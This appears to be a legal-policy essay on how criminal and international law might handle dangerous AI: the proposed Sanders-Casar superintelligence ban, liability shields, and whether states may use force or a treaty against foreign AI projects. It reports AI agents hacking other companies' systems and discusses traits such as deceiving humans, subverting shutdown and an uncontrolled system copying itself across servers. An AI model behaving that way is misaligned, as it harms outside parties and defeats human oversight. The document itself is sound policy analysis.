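The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were "violating the law", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). A human who did the same would have committed a crime. But the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that someone intentionally accessed or damaged a computer. No one at the companies behind the agents seems to have intended the break-ins, and prosecutors can't charge software.

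Florida has tested a similar gap in a case of alleged misuse. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that had killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT had advised the accused gunman on weapons and on when the campus would be busy, and that he would charge a person who had given the same advice with murder. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers of a kind widely available online and had not encouraged violence. Florida law treats anyone who helps with a crime as equally guilty, but the helper normally has to intend the crime to happen. Nobody suggests that OpenAI intended the shooting, and the investigation does not appear to have led to charges.

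Prosecutors can bring charges over deaths without proving intent, but they must still prove that the defendant's conduct caused them. New York charged the company Warner-Lambert with manslaughter after a dust explosion at its chewing-gum factory killed six workers in 1976. Although the company's insurer had warned it about the dust, the state's highest court dismissed the charges because the evidence didn't establish what had set off the explosion or that the company could have foreseen that trigger. In an AI case, both might be even harder to prove, because developers often can't explain why a model did what it did.

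An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in 1980 after three teenagers burned to death in a Pinto, whose fuel tank was prone to rupture when the car was hit from behind. In 2020, the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter because its neglected power line had started a wildfire. The criminal fine was about $3.5 million, and no executive was charged. Existing law can therefore punish a company whose carelessness kills dozens of people, though only mildly. It could not punish anyone for human extinction, the outcome that worries Krueger most, because nobody would be left to prosecute.

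### What the weapons statutes punish

Federal weapons laws allow punishment before any harm occurs, because they make it a crime to make or keep dangerous items. They differ in what prosecutors must prove about a person's purpose. The main bioweapons offence applies to someone who develops or holds an agent for use as a weapon, and the maximum sentence is life. A lesser offence in the same statute covers anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity that has no reasonable peaceful justification. It carries a maximum of ten years, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the owner planned an attack.

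Congress went further with smallpox in 2004, setting a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for anyone who knowingly makes or possesses the variola virus, which causes the disease, without the health secretary's authority. A scientist who synthesised the virus without that authority to develop a vaccine would be guilty of the same offence as a terrorist. The same minimum applies to anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority. The law doesn't require a plan to use the weapon, although it defines an atomic weapon partly by the device's main purpose.

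Federal hazardous-waste law allows up to 15 years in prison for a person who breaks certain rules knowing that this puts someone else in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In 2000 a judge sentenced the owner of an Idaho fertiliser company to 17 years on this and other charges. The owner had sent workers without proper protection to clean out a tank that contained cyanide, and one of them suffered permanent brain damage.

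| Law | Required state of mind | Must the person want to hurt anyone? | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Knowingly develops or holds an agent for use as a weapon | In effect, yes | Up to life |
| Biological agents without a peaceful justification | Knowingly possesses | No | Up to 10 years |
| Smallpox virus | Knowingly makes or possesses | No | 25 years to life |
| Atomic weapons | Knowingly takes part in development | No | 25 years to life |
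| Hazardous waste | Knows that others are in imminent danger | No | Up to 15 years |
| Reckless endangerment in New York | Reckless | No | Under 1 year, or up to 7 with depraved indifference |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Reckless | No | Up to 20 years |

The smallpox law is the best American precedent for a criminal ban on superintelligence. It shows that Congress will impose very long sentences without proof of malice when an object is dangerous enough. But nobody has a test for superintelligence comparable to the one for smallpox. A laboratory can sequence a virus and compare it with a reference, and the smallpox statute sets a genetic cut-off of 85% for altered strains. The weapons laws in the table also require knowledge, which is a higher grade of fault than recklessness.

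### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would direct the United States to seek international agreements to do the same. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined superintelligence as systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say that existing models already fit that description. But by the time they introduced the bill, the sponsors were describing an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation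 to Create New Federal Agency*.

The bill would also ban systems that fall short of superintelligence but show any of six "precursor" traits. Del Schlangen writes in Reason that two of these are the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors have also singled out systems that can subvert a shutdown command. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and a company would break the law even if it used the system only internally.

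Separately, the bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and could review models. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as Landes explains in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at about 40% of their top speed would take nine or ten months to perform that many. By outside estimates, OpenAI passed this threshold with GPT-4 in 2023. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose systemic risk, but it requires developers to test and report on them rather than stop work.

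Under Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, certain company decision-makers, and individuals who don't belong to a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This wording seems to spare ordinary engineers. The bill also includes a ten-year bar from the industry. A company could forfeit its intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, and could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter.

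Sanders and Casar describe the 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It is milder than the main one, because knowingly helping to develop an atomic weapon carries a minimum sentence of more than 20 years. It matches the maximum in another federal law, which covers people who willfully take part in a terrorist power's nuclear programme. But the bill requires only recklessness, a level of fault more typical of dangerous driving, while both of those laws require more.

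### The case for the bill

The sponsors argue that the companies have already accepted that development should stop or pause in some circumstances. Sanders's office quotes earlier pledges by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if a system became too dangerous, and a similar pledge by Anthropic to pause. It says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these pledges. A criminal law would turn them into legal duties. Casar told reporters that letting companies set safety limits according to their own appetite for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", as Roll Call reported. He slightly exaggerates, but nuclear operators, for example, do not set their own limits on the risk of a meltdown.

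Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz, who was speaking for himself, thinks that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome if AI development continues on its present path. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of politicians who don't understand the technology, though it doesn't prove that the danger is real.

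A ban on superintelligence had wide support before Congress took up the idea. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it along with tens of thousands of others. The statement included no penalties and did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed. Its ban could end once both conditions were met, whereas the bill's ban on superintelligence has no built-in end.

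That difference has lost the bill some likely allies. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for a "more measured approach". The sponsors could meet much of this criticism by adopting the statement's two conditions. They would give up little protection by dropping the word "permanent", because any future Congress could repeal the ban anyway. Other opponents, such as ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, object mainly to the economic cost.

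### Does the bill outlaw models already in use?

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the bill would ban today's leading models. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that current AI can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on their list of forbidden traits. By the sponsors' own account, then, frontier developers already have systems that the bill would make it a crime to possess.

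The sponsors can reply that they intend the bill to cover models already in use. Casar said the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. It is normal to ban a product already on sale if it turns out to be too dangerous. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish a company for building a model before the law took effect, but not for keeping it running afterwards. The new department could also supervise the removal of a dangerous capability, so a company might be able to keep a modified version of its model.

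This reply is sound within its limits, but it makes the bill a much bigger step than its title suggests. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and Tom's Guide says it wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both are right, since plenty of weaker systems would remain legal. But an office worker who relies on one of the best models could lose it or get a less capable version. Lawmakers should know that before they vote on a bill called a superintelligence ban.

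Schlangen also objects that the bill bases punishment on what systems could do, not on harm they have done. This objection is weak on its own, because the smallpox law and drunk-driving laws do the same. The vagueness of the traits is a more serious problem. The bill defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and a prosecutor and a company might disagree in good faith about whether a coding assistant "greatly" accelerates research. The trait of deceiving humans could apply to nearly any model, since a user can tell it to play a liar in a game.

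Under the US Constitution, a criminal law must give people fair warning of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it made judges imagine a typical version of a crime and then guess how risky that version was. The Court saw no general problem with a jury applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. By that reasoning, a ban on a model that has passed a specified hacking test would probably survive, but a ban on anything that could lead to superintelligence looks much more vulnerable because it depends on a prediction about technology that doesn't exist.

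Congress could fix the bill by borrowing an approach from drug law. It lets the attorney general temporarily add a new drug to the banned list, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 1991. Congress could similarly let the new department publish a test for each trait and the score at which a system counts as having it. Criminal penalties would apply only to companies that kept or built such a system after the test took effect. The department would have to update the tests constantly, and companies might train their models to score below the threshold, but executives would know in advance what they could be imprisoned for.

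### Is recklessness enough for a 20-year sentence?

Schlangen also objects that the penalties apply to people who broke the law recklessly as well as those who did so on purpose. Punishing recklessness is not unusual in itself, since recklessness is the Model Penal Code's default standard of fault and is enough for manslaughter.

The best reply to Schlangen is that an AI developer, unlike a weapon-maker, often learns what it has made only after training. A ban that required knowledge would therefore hardly ever apply to the decision to start training. It would also give executives a reason not to commission forecasts of what their next model could do, since a forecast might give them the knowledge that a prosecutor would have to prove. A recklessness standard applies to an executive who knows there is a substantial risk that the next model will have a forbidden trait and trains it anyway.

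The recklessness standard still leaves some incentive to avoid learning about risks, because a person who never noticed a risk isn't reckless. But the head of a frontier AI company would have a hard time convincing a jury that he had never considered the possibility of automated AI research.

The length of the sentence is harder to defend. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who recklessly kills someone faces at most ten years in prison, and the federal maximum for involuntary manslaughter is eight. The bill would allow 20 years for recklessly building a forbidden system that harmed no one. Supporters can fairly answer that the system might have killed millions, and that a sentence imposed after a catastrophe would come too late. But the bill would set the same maximum for an executive who misjudged whether a model "greatly" accelerates research and one who secretly trained a superintelligence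 in defiance of a court order.

Congress could keep the 20-year maximum for people who knowingly build a forbidden system and set a much lower one for recklessness. It could also protect a company that discovers a forbidden trait, reports it within a day or so and shuts the system down. American rules on dangerous biology research already set a 24-hour reporting deadline. Without such protection, a company that reported a precursor trait in a finished model would be admitting that it possessed an illegal object.

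For many executives, a ban from working in the industry may be a more appropriate penalty than prison. It removes a reckless person from the work without treating them like a terrorist, and a jury might be more willing to convict if prison were not the usual result.

### Casar's narrower ban and the new Congress

In November 2026 Casar began to promote a narrower target, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then repeat the process. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on it should be a priority in the next Congress and might even attract Republicans. This was just after METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research and development.

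A narrower ban has the advantage of targeting the process that could most quickly take AI beyond human control, while leaving alone the many products that merely answer questions or write software. But according to Reason, when Casar was asked how it would work, he pointed to his existing bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. A workable definition would have to distinguish an engineer who uses an AI assistant to fix a bug in training code from a system that plans, runs and approves its own experiments. Human approval might be a better dividing line than speed. For example, a law could require a named person to approve each new training run and each change to a model's safeguards, although a manager could approve hundreds of them without reading any.

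Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that month's midterm elections, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona responded by calling for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar had wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won. But both versions were still in committee after the election and will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

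They will also face a president who can veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes. Concern about AI does cross party lines. In September, Sanders attended a conference on the subject alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Even so, the full ban has very little chance of becoming law before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless he changes his mind, either on his own or because of a disaster. The skinny bill has a better chance, but probably still not a good one.

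### A shield for developers who were merely careless

An Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would instead protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by their models. These harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. The protection would apply if the developer hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it.

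Illinois's SB 3444 and the federal Sanders-Casar bill both set the threshold at recklessness, but they apply it to different conduct. The Sanders-Casar bill makes it a crime for an executive to recklessly build a forbidden system, whether or not anything goes wrong. SB 3444 removes a developer's protection only if the developer recklessly caused a disaster.

The Illinois bill would therefore excuse negligence, the easiest kind of fault to establish in the incidents of 2026. Suppose a company failed to check whether a test was connected to the internet, and its agents shut down a hospital network and killed 100 patients. If nobody at the company had noticed the risk, the families would probably get nothing from the company, even though any competent engineer would have checked. The requirement to publish a safety protocol partly makes up for this, but frontier developers' published policies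 have been vague about how much risk is acceptable, and a company could publish a weak protocol and keep its protection.

Supporters of a liability shield can argue that a single lawsuit over a mass disaster could bankrupt a company that had tried to behave well. This is a weak argument for making victims pay for a company's negligence, though it does support capping damages or requiring insurance.

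### Crimes of failing to prevent harm

Legislatures can also make it a crime for a company to neglect its precautions. Under Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, if someone working for a company pays a bribe to win business for it, the company is guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures in place. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that any director knew. Parliament later applied the same idea to tax evasion and fraud. Darryl Slabe's proposed AI offence reverses the burden of proof in a similar way.

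Slabe's offence would be easier to prosecute than reckless endangerment, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what executives were thinking. But it would apply only after somebody had been seriously harmed. Britain's workplace safety act of 1974 goes further, making it a crime for an employer to expose the public to a risk that it could reasonably have avoided, even if nobody falls ill. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum because its cooling system contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The prosecution had to show only a possible danger to people outside, not that anyone had breathed in the bacteria.

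An offence modelled on that law would suit the failures of 2026 better than any existing American crime. A company that ran hacking agents without monitoring them would be exposing outsiders to risk, and it would have to show that better precautions weren't reasonably practicable. The British law allows unlimited fines for companies and up to two years in prison for individuals, including managers whose consent or neglect led to the offence. A legislature might want longer prison terms for AI, but it could justify them by the scale of the danger without claiming that the managers were building a weapon.

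Such a law would treat the work itself as legitimate. A company that took every reasonable precaution could build superintelligence without committing a crime, even if the best available precautions were far from adequate.

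## May a state use force against a danger that nobody intends?

Criminal law works only on people whom a country's police can arrest. If a dangerous AI project is abroad and has its own government's support, another government that fears it may consider sabotage or bombing. International law gives states very little room to use force unilaterally against a disaster that nobody intends. Two other routes are better. A country can agree in advance to let others act on its soil, and the UN Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace even if nobody means any harm.

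### The ban on force and the right of self-defence

Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Charter has two exceptions still in use. The Security Council may take or authorise action, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

"Armed attack" is a narrower term than "force". A country whose border post comes under brief fire has suffered illegal force, but it may not be entitled to bomb the other side in return. Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012) admit in *Article 51*, part of a standard commentary on the Charter, that this gap can leave a victim without effective protection, but they defend it because small exchanges of fire can grow into wars. The victim may still use force on its own territory, apply peaceful pressure, or go to the Security Council.

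The classic test of self-defence comes from a raid in 1837. Canadian rebels were using an American steamship, the *Caroline*, to carry supplies across the Niagara River, so British and Canadian forces crossed to the American side and set the ship on fire. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had done nothing excessive. James Green, in *Self-Defence*, reduces the modern law to three questions: whether the state suffered an armed attack, whether force was its last resort, and whether it used no more force than it needed to meet the danger.

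Lawyers also apply Webster's words to self-defence against attacks that have not happened yet. On a strict reading of Article 51, a state must wait until an attack begins. The legal journal Justice quotes the usual reply that no state can be expected to wait for a first blow that may destroy its ability to resist. Many governments accept self-defence against an attack that is about to start, but far fewer accept it against a more distant danger. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

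### Does an armed attack need a hostile purpose?

In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, came close to requiring an intent to harm. During the Iran-Iraq war, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later, American warships wrecked two Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988, an American frigate struck a mine, and the United States attacked two more oil complexes. Iran sued the United States over the attacks on its oil facilities.

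The ICJ (2003) put the burden of proof on the United States and found that it had not shown that Iran fired the missile or laid the mine. Mines found near the frigate had serial numbers matching Iranian ones, which the judges called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The judges also thought that the incidents of 1987 would not have added up to an armed attack even if Iran had been responsible for all of them. They reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular tanker, and that nobody had shown that Iran laid its mines with "the specific intention of harming" American ships.

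If self-defence requires that kind of intention, an AI accident can never justify it. Green thinks the court was wrong. He imagines a state that mines a busy shipping lane without warning and sinks a passing foreign ship. Under the court's reasoning, the ship's country might have no right to respond, because the mine was not meant for it in particular. States would then have a reason to attack indiscriminately. Green finds no basis for the requirement in any treaty, or in how governments judge one another's claims, and concludes that only the gravity of the attack should count.

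Green is persuasive about mines, but his argument gives a government little support for using force against careless AI development. His minelayer may not care whom the mines hit, but it lays them on purpose, whereas a developer whose system escapes has not deliberately attacked anyone. When fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe in 1986, no government claimed a right to bomb Soviet reactors in self-defence.

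The *Oil Platforms* judgment is also a shaky authority. The court rejected Iran's claim for compensation on other grounds, so it arguably didn't need to discuss self-defence at such length. *The Oil Platforms Case*, a commentary on the judgment, concludes that the court dealt with the subject "in an inadequate way". In *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, Bruno Simma (2003), one of the judges, thought that a state may answer hostile military action with immediate and proportionate military measures even if the action falls short of an armed attack. His view would narrow the gap that Nolte and Randelzhofer defend, but it still assumes hostile military action.

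A military AI system that malfunctions is a closer case. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, imagines a state that sends a drone into another country to kill a terrorist. The drone's facial recognition fails, and it kills a civilian instead. Buchan concludes from state practice that a state can break the ban on force without intending to use force against the victim state, though most commentators disagree. If he is right, a government can't excuse what its military AI does by saying that nobody wanted the result. But his examples all involve states that deploy AI in operations against or inside other countries, not companies that train models at home.

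### A foreign project that may escape control

Suppose country A learns that a company in country B is about to train an AI system that the company's own staff fear they could not control. B's government knows this and has let the company go ahead. A's experts estimate a 10% chance that the system will kill a great many people, including most of the people in B.

A has no good claim of self-defence, because nobody has attacked it or plans to. The company is not part of B's government, and a state is generally responsible for a private firm's conduct only if the state directs or controls that conduct. Even a government programme would probably not justify self-defence. The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.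 They were writing about a strategic rival, and the case for using force against a careless company is even weaker.

A's best argument is about timing. Some governments, including the American and British ones, now judge imminence partly by whether the victim will get another chance to stop the attack. The last chance to stop an uncontrollable AI system might come before its training ends, even if the disaster followed years later. This makes sense as reasoning about danger, but it relaxes only the requirement that the attack be close, and the governments that adopted it had planned attacks in mind. A would have to persuade other countries to drop the requirement that there be an attacker. Nolte and Randelzhofer hold that such a large change to Article 51 needs general acceptance, not just assertion by a few states.

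A would also struggle to show that force was its last resort. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, and the judges took this as a sign that attacking the platforms had not been necessary. The navy hit one platform that was not in the original plan, as a "target of opportunity". The judges also refused to let a government decide for itself what was necessary. A would therefore have to warn B, share its evidence and try peaceful pressure first. Its evidence might be leaked messages and a disputed forecast, which would be hard to put before judges who found satellite pictures and matching serial numbers inadequate.

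International law places few limits on what B's company is doing. Lubin complains in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that the UN Charter and the laws of war barely regulate how states develop even military technology in peacetime. They mostly apply once somebody threatens or uses force.

A has more legal freedom if it uses secret sabotage. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting a rival's training data would rarely amount to force, so the saboteur wouldn't need to claim self-defence. It might still be unlawful intervention if it coerced the rival over something the rival is entitled to decide for itself, but they believe a carefully designed operation could avoid that too. The milder threats in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction are therefore easier to defend legally than its bombing threats. Sabotage that caused physical destruction could still count as force, as many lawyers say of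 Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010.

The AI incidents of 2026 were far below all these thresholds. Australia, for example, answered the Medicare breach with a parliamentary inquiry.

### Duties to prevent harm, and the plea of necessity

Other parts of international law deal with accidents much better than self-defence does. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible for the unintended damage that fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had done to farms and forests in Washington State. Lawyers derive from this and later cases a duty on every state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't cause serious harm elsewhere. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law, set out what this duty involves. A state should require permission for hazardous activities, assess the risks,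 warn the countries that might suffer, and consult them. The Commission expressly included activities with a low probability of disastrous harm.

That description fits advanced AI well. However, the Commission's text covers harm through physical consequences, so it would apply to an engineered plague but perhaps not to a cyberattack that only froze bank accounts.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause extinction. It bases this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm might be irreversible. Lawyers disagree about how far the precautionary principle binds anyone. Even if the paper is right, the duty falls on B, which must control its own company. If B neglects that duty, A may respond with countermeasures,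 such as suspending a trade agreement, but countermeasures may not include force. The precautionary principle also weighs against bombing, because the harm from a war can be irreversible too.

The plea of necessity comes closer to what A wants, because it does not require an attacker. Under the Commission's rules on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The state must not seriously damage another state's essential interests by doing so.

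The International Court of Justice applied this test in 1997 to Hungary, which had abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube because it feared environmental damage. The judges accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain enough, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. A 10% estimate that experts dispute would face the same objection. Hungary also lost because it had helped to create the situation. If A were the United States or China, whose own AI companies are in the race, B could argue that A had also helped to create the danger.

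Necessity also can't excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, which include the ban on aggression. A few lawyers think very limited force might fall outside this restriction, but destroying a billion-dollar data centre would be hard to describe as very limited.

### The *Torrey Canyon*

One government bombed foreign property to limit the damage from an accident, and hardly anyone objected. On 18 March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker sailing from Kuwait to Wales, hit a reef between the Scilly Isles and Land's End, off south-west England. It was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. Rares (2017), in *Ships that Changed the Law*, calls the wreck the world's first major oil tanker disaster.

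The legal position was unclear. The ship flew the Liberian flag, a Bermudian company owned it, and a British company had chartered it. Cline (1967), in *Canyon law*, written less than two weeks after the wreck, doubted whether the reef was within English jurisdiction. The International Law Commission later described it as outside British territorial waters.

Britain first let a salvage team try to refloat the ship, and an explosion killed one of its members. After the hull broke up on 26 March, the government sent aircraft to bomb the wreck and burn the remaining oil, using high explosive, jet fuel and napalm. Over 12 days the whole cargo spilled or burned, according to Pop History Dig's *Torrey Canyon Spill*, and slicks reached both the British and French coasts. Britain said that the danger was extreme and that everything else had failed, but it offered no legal theory for the bombing.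 Neither Liberia nor anyone else protested.

Britain's bombing of the wrecked ship is now a standard example of necessity. A Liberian inquiry blamed the wreck on the captain's negligence, but nobody thought Britain's right to act depended on his state of mind.

A 1969 treaty, usually called the Intervention Convention, lets a coastal state act on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution from a shipping accident. The state must normally consult the country whose flag the ship flies first, but it may act at once in an extreme emergency. Its measures must be proportionate to the damage it faces. To judge this, it must consider how large and how probable the damage would be if it did nothing, how likely its measures are to work, and how much damage they might do. If it goes further than it reasonably needs to, it must pay compensation.

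The *Torrey Canyon* oil spill shows why a government should weigh the harm its own measures might do. Britain sprayed about 10,000 tons of detergent along the Cornish coast to disperse the oil, and biologists later concluded that the detergent killed more shore life than the oil did.

The convention is a good model for thinking about unintended danger because its test for intervention depends on probability, effectiveness and side effects, not motive. But it is a poor precedent for attacking an AI laboratory. By the time the bombers arrived, the *Torrey Canyon* was an abandoned, unusable wreck in open water, and the oil was plain to see. A data centre has staff and guards, stands on another country's territory, and belongs to people who think it is valuable and safe. The convention doesn't permit action on another state's soil, and it doesn't even cover warships or other government ships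 on non-commercial service.

The nearest AI equivalent to the wreck would be a system that its developer could no longer control, copying itself across rented servers in several countries. Governments could agree in advance that any country under threat may disable such a system remotely, after consulting the host country if there is time. Since nobody benefits from an uncontrolled system, few countries would have much reason to refuse.

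| Legal route | Does it need a hostile actor? | Could it justify bombing a foreign AI facility? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Probably | Very unlikely without an actual or imminent attack |
| Duty to prevent cross-border harm | No | No, only peaceful countermeasures |
| Plea of necessity | No | Almost certainly not |
| Intervention Convention | No | No, it covers only ships at sea |
| Advance consent by treaty | No | Possibly, in countries that agreed |
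| Security Council authorisation | No | Yes, if no permanent member vetoes it |

### A treaty that would permit force

The best-known proposal to use force against AI projects comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a March 2023 article for TIME, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not agreed to the halt, and should fear a breach of the halt more than a war between nations. Critics accused him of advocating violence. He replied that he meant enforcement by governments under an international agreement, and that attacks by individuals would be wrong and useless.

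The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, develops the idea. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would begin. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models.

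To make the limits enforceable, the draft bans anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about 18 days to reach the monitored level and five years to reach the banned one. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly quickly, but anyone seeking superintelligence would need a much larger one, which is harder to hide.

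When one member accuses another of breaking the treaty, Article XI requires the accused government to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which Article XII governs.

| Issue | What Article XII provides | Weak point |
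|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Credible evidence" of work aimed at superintelligence, under way or imminent | No one else has to confirm it first |
| Earlier steps | Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the Security Council | A state may skip them in an emergency |
| Permitted means | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes on AI hardware | It doesn't explicitly rank these by severity |
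| Harm to civilians | States minimise it "wherever practical" | This is "subject to mission requirements" |
| Aims | No annexation, regime change or seizure of resources | Motives are hard to prove |
| Openness | A public statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping | The state may delay it for security reasons |
| Review | The Executive Council checks whether the action was necessary and proportionate | It does so afterwards, and its first members are the United States and China |

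A version of *Protective Actions* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares of MIRI. This version also requires the council to report its findings to a conference of all the members. That is a modest improvement because smaller countries would at least learn what the council found.

Article XII applies even to governments and companies that mean no harm. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, whatever its makers hoped for. They particularly want to deter governments that wrongly expect to benefit from a recklessly built one. If their estimate of the danger is right, this is sensible, and it fits the ethical accounts that allow people to stop a reckless developer who wishes them no harm.

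The wording of Article XII doesn't entirely match this purpose, because it refers to activities "aimed at" building or deploying superintelligence. That clearly covers a company that deliberately pursues superintelligence to cure diseases, but it may not cover one that trains an oversized model just to sell a better coding assistant and gets something much more powerful than it expected. The treaty could instead tie protective actions to the size of the training run or the forbidden research, which inspectors can check.

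### Is the treaty legal, and whom would it bind?

Article XII bases protective actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, and states that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. For the reasons above, most international lawyers would reject this. Consent would be a better legal basis for the draft. A government may allow foreign forces to act on its territory, and by joining the treaty it would arguably do so in advance. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 similarly gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

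A treaty can't take away the rights of a country that hasn't consented to it, so a strike on that country's data centre would probably be an armed attack, to which the country could lawfully respond with force. The same problem arises with a country that leaves the treaty. The draft requires 12 months' notice and the removal of all large chip clusters, and it allows protective actions against former members for as long as they pursue superintelligence.

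Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including Stuxnet, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These all targeted suspected weapons programmes and are better evidence of what powerful states do than of what the law allows. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argued that neither of the UN Charter's exceptions to its ban on force applied to the much larger American attack on Iran that began in February 2026.

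The Security Council could fill this gap. It may act against any "threat to the peace", and in 2014 it applied that phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which nobody had intended. It did not authorise force against Ebola, but it can authorise force against any threat it identifies. The United States and China hold two of the Council's five vetoes, so a treaty they both supported would face only three other possible vetoes. The draft mentions an appeal to the Council only as one of several steps to try first. Requiring the Council's approval for strikes on non-members would fix the proposal's worst legal defect, but it would also let Russia, Britain or France veto a strike, and it might cause a fatal delay.

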